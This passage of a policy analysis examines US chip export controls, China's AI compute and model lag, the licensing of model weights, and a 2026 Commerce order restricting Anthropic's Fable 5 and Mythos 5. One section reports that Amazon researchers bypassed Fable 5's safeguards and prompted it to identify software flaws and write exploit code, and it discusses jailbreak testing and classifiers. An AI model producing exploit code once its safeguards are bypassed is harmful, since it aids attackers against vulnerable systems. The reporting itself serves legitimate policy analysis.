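Chip controls can weaken a country's AI models only if several things happen in turn. Its companies must import fewer chips and have less computing power overall as a result. They must then train smaller models, or train them later, and end up with weaker models or too little capacity to serve customers. Researchers can count chips fairly well, but they find it much harder to tell how much of a model's weakness comes from a lack of chips.

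### China's share of the world's computing power

Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping them. In 2025 Nvidia still sold more AI cards there than all Chinese chipmakers together, with 2.2 million to their roughly 1.65 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. That gave Nvidia 55% of the market, down from the 95% it claims to have had before. Huawei made about half of the Chinese companies' cards. IDC must have included many weaker cards, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide that year, and nearly half of those cannot have gone to China.

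Computing power is a better measure of China's AI hardware than the number of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Epoch estimated how many leading chips each manufacturer had sold, then used company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports to divide them among owners. China's share has fallen because the rest of the world added chips faster.

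Chinese figures lead to a similar estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and that IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, and an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so IDC's forecast equals about 1.05 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which makes China's 5% about 1 million. Tao also cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China. The two percentages are probably based on different kinds of count, so the difference between them does not measure a decline.

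The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents raises the share to about 8%, and the top of Epoch's range would raise it to about 13%. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add more, but nobody has published a reliable total for them.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, so its output is the best guide to how far Chinese companies can replace Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should make 5.9 million that year, equal to 23 million H100s.

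Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million chips by working out how many each of Huawei's sources of memory could support. About 750,000 use ordinary memory, which is slower than HBM. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or obtained from smugglers in 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled this year. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

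McGuire multiplied public estimates of Huawei's production by the performance in Huawei's published plans. His high case doubles his median case, in case Huawei makes far more than outsiders think. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared Huawei's production with all American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
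|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Nvidia | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | Nvidia | About 0.5% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Nvidia | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| Institute for Progress | Equal to 62,000–160,000 B300s | United States | 1–2% |

Estimates of Huawei's output differ severalfold, but even the highest is far below Nvidia's. These estimates exclude other Chinese designers, which together sell roughly as many cards as Huawei. If those cards also matched Huawei's in total computing power, China's output would still be under 8% of Nvidia's. Cambricon, one of the largest of these designers, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for the same factories and memory.

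Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC to make its processors. SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect by assuming that 70% of phone processors measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² processors would work. Huawei's main 2025 chip joined two pieces of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 chip joins two of about 400 mm². At that defect rate, the change would raise the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%. Huawei gave up some performance per chip, probably to get more working chips.

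The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output of AI processors more than SMIC's factory capacity does. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI processors need at most 20,000 of those. HBM is much scarcer. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis figures, projects that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

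Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

This gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. China's growing supply of memory closes much of the first gap, but the second widens because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. Epoch AI's rough calculation is that even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make only 12–18% as much in 2030 as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

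How well a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia chip also depends on what it is used for. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Inference depends more on memory speed than training does, so a Chinese company can replace Nvidia chips more cheaply for inference than for training, if it can get Huawei's chips and its engineers can make Huawei's less mature software work well.

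### Smaller and later training runs

Chinese developers trained their leading models of 2025 with much less compute than the largest American runs used. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which considers the compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
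|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

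All three Chinese models used less compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI released at least 22 months before any of them, and scored far higher. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max. If compute alone decided how good a model is, and frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, those ratios would put Kimi K2 Thinking 21 months behind and Qwen3-Max 11 months behind. Epoch AI's average measured lag is seven months, so Chinese developers have made up a good part of the shortfall in other ways, such as using better training methods and, in some cases, training on the outputs of American models.

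There is also some evidence of delays. In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, with officials' encouragement, but failed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The delay resulted directly from trying to replace Nvidia's chips, although the Chinese government's preference for domestic hardware contributed to it.

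The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad may cause more delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One source estimated that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.AI has also missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but partly because American developers have become better at stopping others from training on their models' outputs.

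Less is known about whether a lack of chips has limited service to customers. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies could not get the chips. He also found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. But lower spending could partly reflect lower revenue. Chinese developers also reach many foreign users by publishing their weights, which lets other companies supply the computing power.

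### How far Chinese models lag

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index measures how well models perform on tests, but not how many people their developers can serve.

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It treats models like students sitting an exam, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

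p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts abilities into points, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as V4's.

DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it solved only 32% of the hacking tasks to GPT-5.5's 71%, and scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test that CAISI built. A developer cannot prepare a model for private questions, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. But V4's weak subjects count for more in CAISI's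 average than they would for a user who mainly wants mathematics.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag. In July 2026 it judged that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute tested skills such as finding security flaws and carrying out longer cyberattacks, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. Its result therefore applies to cyber tasks, and it excludes Chinese models whose weights are private.

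UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month, just after it reached first place on a popular coding leaderboard. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 cases. The two institutes ran only a few of their usual tests, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

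| Source | Models compared | Lag | Main thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Price and capacity to serve users |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months | Chinese closed models; which country made the open ones |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months | Chinese models released since |
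| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Skills other than cyber |
| DeepSeek | V4 and frontier models, April 2026 | 3–6 months | Private tests |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. A small gap in scores can also understate the difference in ability, because scores bunch together when most good models do well on a test, as they did in CAISI's mathematics tests. All of these comparisons use models that developers have released or let others test, so they would miss a stronger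 model that a company had not shared.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, but an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, according to *China is falling behind in the AI race* in The Decoder. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. The British results suggest that the lag was shrinking until the summer. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Release timing explains some of this disagreement. If a Chinese model matches an American one four months after the American release, and the next Chinese advance comes six months later, the measured lag rises to ten months just before that advance and then drops.

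### The efficiency objection

Critics of the controls point out that Chinese developers have come close to the frontier anyway. DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 13 points higher. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to find such savings, so the controls may have made Chinese developers more efficient.

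The second part of the objection is that the controls created customers for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's shipments of AI chips rose from about 507,000 in 2024 to a projected 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, and Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which better software attracts more users. Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of advanced lithography by stacking processors, though it does not plan to stack its AI processors until 2030. The equipment for stacking is mostly free of export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of it, earned 45% of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half.

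One reply is that efficiency gains help whoever has more chips at least as much. If a new training method triples the useful work from every chip, a country with the equivalent of 1 million H100s then has the equivalent of 3 million, and a rival with 10 million has 30 million, still ten times as many. This assumes the rival can use the method too, which is usually true of Chinese methods because DeepSeek and others publish their models and describe how they trained them.

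The reply is more convincing if a government wants to stay ahead than if it wants to deny a rival a particular ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few American models had done before. As training becomes more efficient, Chinese developers will reach any given level of ability with fewer chips, however far ahead the best American models are by then.

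Supporters of the controls also cite statements by Chinese developers. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper. Moonshot's reported fears about losing its overseas computing are consistent with this. However, American companies also complain of shortages, so a developer's statement that it needs more chips does not prove that the controls caused the shortage.

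When China turned away Nvidia's H20, McGuire thought it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, but China later refused most of the H200s too. These refusals are hard to reconcile with a desperate shortage, although Chinese developers could still rent better chips abroad.

The third reply is that the controls have taken years to have their full effect. Chinese companies bought large numbers of weakened Nvidia chips while they were legal, and smugglers supplied others. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite the controls, according to The Decoder. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. These numbers are good evidence that China's chip supply before 2026 is a poor measure of what it can make by itself. However, supporters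 of the controls could make the same argument every year as long as Chinese companies keep finding new sources.

### Research spending and the cost to US suppliers

Chinese companies have responded to the controls by spending more on research at home, as Clayton and colleagues found in company earnings calls. Huawei's spending on research and development rose from 131.7 billion yuan in 2019, when the United States put the company on the Entity List, to 179.7 billion yuan in 2024, or from about 15% of its revenue to about 21%. Only part of that increase can be a response to American controls, because Huawei had been raising its research budget for years before 2019 and also spends it on phones, cars and telecoms.

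Among American suppliers, Nvidia has lost the most sales. China's share of its revenue fell from 20–25% before the controls to about 2%, from licensed Hopper chips, in the quarter ending in October 2026. At Nvidia's current revenue of about $120 billion a quarter, the old share would be worth $24–30 billion. Nvidia has lost far less than that so far because other customers are waiting for every chip it can make. If the shortage ends, the loss of the Chinese market will cost it much more, and by then Chinese buyers may have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips.

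Companies without Nvidia's long queue of customers have less protection against losses from export controls. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three other economists found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after export controls hit their Chinese customers. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and they often dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover. The study covered controls on many kinds of technology, most of which took effect before the AI chip rules. It therefore suggests how such losses spread but does not measure the cost of the chip rules.

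### What would have happened without the controls

Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have had more chips. If they bought a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, or about 1.2 million chips, they would add the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, more than five times what Huawei will make that year. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $47 billion. Four American companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion on data centers and other investment this year. If Chinese cloud companies still spend a seventh as much, their investment budget is about $105 billion. They could probably have afforded most of the chips, especially since better chips would have given them a reason to borrow and invest more.

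McGuire made a similar calculation for a smaller number, estimating that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Both calculations assume that Beijing would let the chips in. Beijing might have had less reason to distrust American suppliers without the controls, but it had begun to subsidise a domestic chip industry long before October 2022.

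The effect on models is much harder to estimate because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. Developers in other countries are an imperfect comparison. The French company Mistral AI could buy any chip it could afford, yet its Mistral Medium 3 of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek-R1 had reached four months earlier. Free access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, but China also equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity, according to McGuire, who considers computing power the only foundation of the American lead. If he is right, China without the controls would lag by much less than seven months, or perhaps not at all.

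Comparing China's lag before and after October 2022 would help show the controls' effect, but Epoch AI's series starts in 2023. The controls have also changed nearly every year, often at the same time as other causes of progress. American investment in AI grew enormously over the same period, which would have lengthened the lag even if China had bought as many chips as before. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans also misread the lag, repeatedly describing China as catching up when evaluations have consistently found it behind, because they mistake its ambitions and resources for results.

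A better test could come in 2027, when Huawei may have used up its foreign memory and the new rule may have closed many overseas data centers to Chinese developers. If compute is the main constraint, the lag should grow well beyond its average of seven months. But American developers are also making their models harder to copy from, so a longer lag would have at least two possible causes. A lag that stayed near seven months despite both measures would be much harder for supporters of chip controls to explain.

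## Licensing model weights and access to models

Chip controls apply before a model is trained. Afterwards, a government can still try to stop foreigners from obtaining its weights or using it through the developer's service. The United States has tried both, through a January 2025 rule on weights and a June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### Sending, querying and publishing

A developer sends weights abroad whenever it copies them to a machine in another country, which is often routine. For example, an American developer may run its model in an Irish data center to answer European customers quickly, and that data center needs a copy of the weights. Whoever controls that copy can train away the model's safeguards and make more copies. Export law has long covered technical files such as blueprints, so officials can treat weights as another such file.

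A foreign customer that only queries a model receives its outputs but not its weights. The developer can see the requests, refuse some of them and close the account at any time. The customer keeps the outputs it has already received, which may include working code or material for training another model.

Publishing the weights lets anyone get a copy, including people whom officials would never have licensed, and nobody can recall the copies. US export regulations generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain without restriction. Under the January 2025 rule, a company could therefore have legally posted its weights on the internet even if sending them to one firm in Dubai would have broken the law.

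| Act | What the foreigner gets | Can the developer undo it? | US licence rule for models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | A copy of the model | Only with the recipient's cooperation | No special classification; general rules on embargoed countries and military uses |
| Answering queries | Outputs | It can stop at once, but not recover past outputs | No general rule; Commerce has used a letter to one company |
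| Publishing weights | A copy of the model, as does everyone else | No | None |

### Classification 4E091

US export regulations sort goods, software and technology into numbered classifications, each with its own licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security created classification 4E091 for model weights on 13 January 2025, in the same rule that capped chip exports by country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the classification covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. The bureau believed no existing model met these criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

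A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A threshold in operations is easy to apply but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training compute at five times the threshold and GPT-5's at about two-thirds of it. If those estimates are right, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index.

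The classification left out published weights, and two further exclusions depended on them. A company could build a closed model on top of a published one without needing a licence for it if its additional training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, that allowed about 5 × 10^25 more. The other exclusion covered any closed model trained with less computing than the largest published one, so the threshold could move:

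threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the largest published model

If a developer in China had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported any closed model trained with less compute without a licence under 4E091. This follows the logic of foreign availability, but the rule compared models by training compute, and the published model might have been much less capable than the closed models.

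Exports to any country needed a licence in principle, but an exception covered companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for exports elsewhere. A Chinese company could not get around this with a subsidiary in London, because the location of its ultimate parent also counted. The rule made some allowance for a developer's permanent foreign staff, who would otherwise have needed licences to work with the weights.

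The rule also included a foreign direct product rule, which applied to weights that a developer anywhere had trained, fine-tuned or compressed on chips subject to US export regulations. If a French company had trained a large enough closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. Most large clusters use American chips, so the rule formally covered nearly every large closed model in the world. It would have affected companies in friendly countries most, because a developer in Beijing had little reason to apply for an American licence and would not have needed one if it published its weights.

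Commerce also tried to stop foreign customers from having models trained in the United States and then taking the weights home. Mondaq's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls on Advanced Chips and AI Models* describes a warning to cloud companies that train advanced models for the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. If a cloud company handed over the weights and they then went abroad illegally, it could be liable for aiding the violation.

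Commerce said in the rule that it left out open weights because, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. There was also the practical reason that a licence requirement would have stopped American companies but not Chinese developers from publishing, and foreigners who wanted an open-weight model would have used a Chinese one.

The May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also covered classification 4E091, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for its limits on renting chips abroad, removed 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to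 Advanced Computing* (2026). The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the repeal largely formalised the existing position.

No developer ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091, so its history is no evidence of whether controlling weights works. The United States now has no rule requiring a licence for weights based on a model's size.

### Open weights and free speech

The exemption for published weights followed advice given in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had asked the agency whether the government should restrict open-weight models, and it advised against restricting those then available. It found too little evidence that publishing weights added enough danger to justify restrictions, given what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.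 It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

That advice concerned models much weaker than Kimi K3. Under the agency's own test, the answer can change in either direction as models improve. A more capable open-weight model could help an attacker more, but it adds less danger if a similarly capable one is already available. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, encouraging American companies to publish weights, partly so that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

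In the United States, a licence requirement for publication would also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a second ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

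Weights are a harder case because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers as a programmer reads code, and most people who download them want to run the model. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend a control on weights in the same way. But researchers do learn from published weights, and Will DePue's study of hardware traces in Chinese models depended on them.

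The closest existing control to licensing model weights covers files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take its designs offline. The group later sued, and the case, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), was still before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in 2023. By then the government was arguing that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files. The Commerce Department had taken over, and it still requires a licence to post such files online if they are ready to load into a printer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a separate challenge to arms export licensing because the rules did not cover what the plaintiff intended to publish.

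These cases leave the constitutional limits uncertain, partly because the government has changed or narrowed its rules before the courts ruled finally. None of them concerned model weights. A narrow control on a model shown to be capable of serious harm would probably be easier to defend than a general licence requirement based on training compute.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

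Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. An executive order of 2 June had set up testing of advanced models before release, but the testing was voluntary.

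The Commerce Department then used export law. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could have either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this requirement the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

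About seven hours later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. The company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Separating foreigners from Americans would have been difficult even with more notice. A provider can estimate where a request comes from, but location doesn't distinguish an Indian citizen working in Seattle from an American colleague. Many requests also come from software, since a company may build the model into a sales or coding tool and send every user's requests through one account. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and sometimes of its customers' own customers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies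 to check all their systems for connections to the models, including automated agents that might send data to the models without being asked.

The global shutdown therefore resulted from the breadth of Commerce's order. An order limited to users in China would have required much less, since Anthropic did not offer its models there.

### The legal basis

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

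Mayer Brown, a law firm, found several weaknesses in this reasoning. Export law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and the letter did not name that item. The regulation's definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI. The military intelligence provision applies to specific countries, while the letter required a licence for everyone, including Canadians and Japanese. However, Mayer Brown thought that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave Commerce some basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

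The biggest change was treating a query as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers neither the software's code nor any technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Cloud companies had relied on this advice for years. Commerce had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services but which Congress has not passed. That support weakens Commerce's case that it already has the authority.

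Mayer Brown suggests a narrower interpretation, in which Commerce may have been targeting certain outputs rather than AI models in general. If a model writes instructions for breaking into a particular system, the answer itself may be controlled information, and sending it abroad could be an export in the ordinary sense. But the letter covered every use of both models, including harmless ones such as writing a birthday poem, which is far more than this theory would require.

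Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. As in the encryption dispute, the government changed course before a court had decided whether it had the power it claimed.

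### How serious was the bypass?

The government explained itself mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security agencies, which might take a few weeks. This is a coherent reason for a short delay, because if a model can find flaws faster than organisations can repair them, giving only defenders access for a few weeks could prevent some damage.

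Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and harmless. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of the bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a certain body of code and fix its flaws. It said those flaws were minor and already known. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had reportedly spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

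Anthropic later tested older and cheaper models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 did not prevent attackers from doing those tasks, because they could have used Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the US government's control.

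Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion. It also tested only what Amazon had reported, so someone might still have been able to extend the method to harder tasks that weaker models cannot do. That possibility was the strongest argument for caution in the first days, but that argument weakened as the order continued without evidence of a more serious bypass.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to a spy abroad, but the order applied only to foreigners because export law gives the Commerce Department no general power over domestic use. The letter made it impractical to serve only Americans, so it had the effect of a product recall, which the administration had already requested without success.

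Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to sell its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In Kahn's article, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher also quoted there, thought the company had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous. The official's account of the jailbreak could explain the order without hostility toward Anthropic, but the government never published its evidence.

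### The terms on which access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for a few days some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5.

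| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Returns worldwide | Remains limited to approved US organisations |

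On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to his letter, which Reuters saw and The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs, to stop the method Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, lend staff to the evaluators, share information about jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. According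 to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

These were large concessions over what Anthropic considered a misunderstanding, though it had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have agreed to some of them anyway. They also lasted longer than the order. Mythos 5 needed no licence after 30 June, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which organisations could have it. Commerce had thus obtained conditions on an American company's future releases without writing a rule.

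### How far one letter reaches

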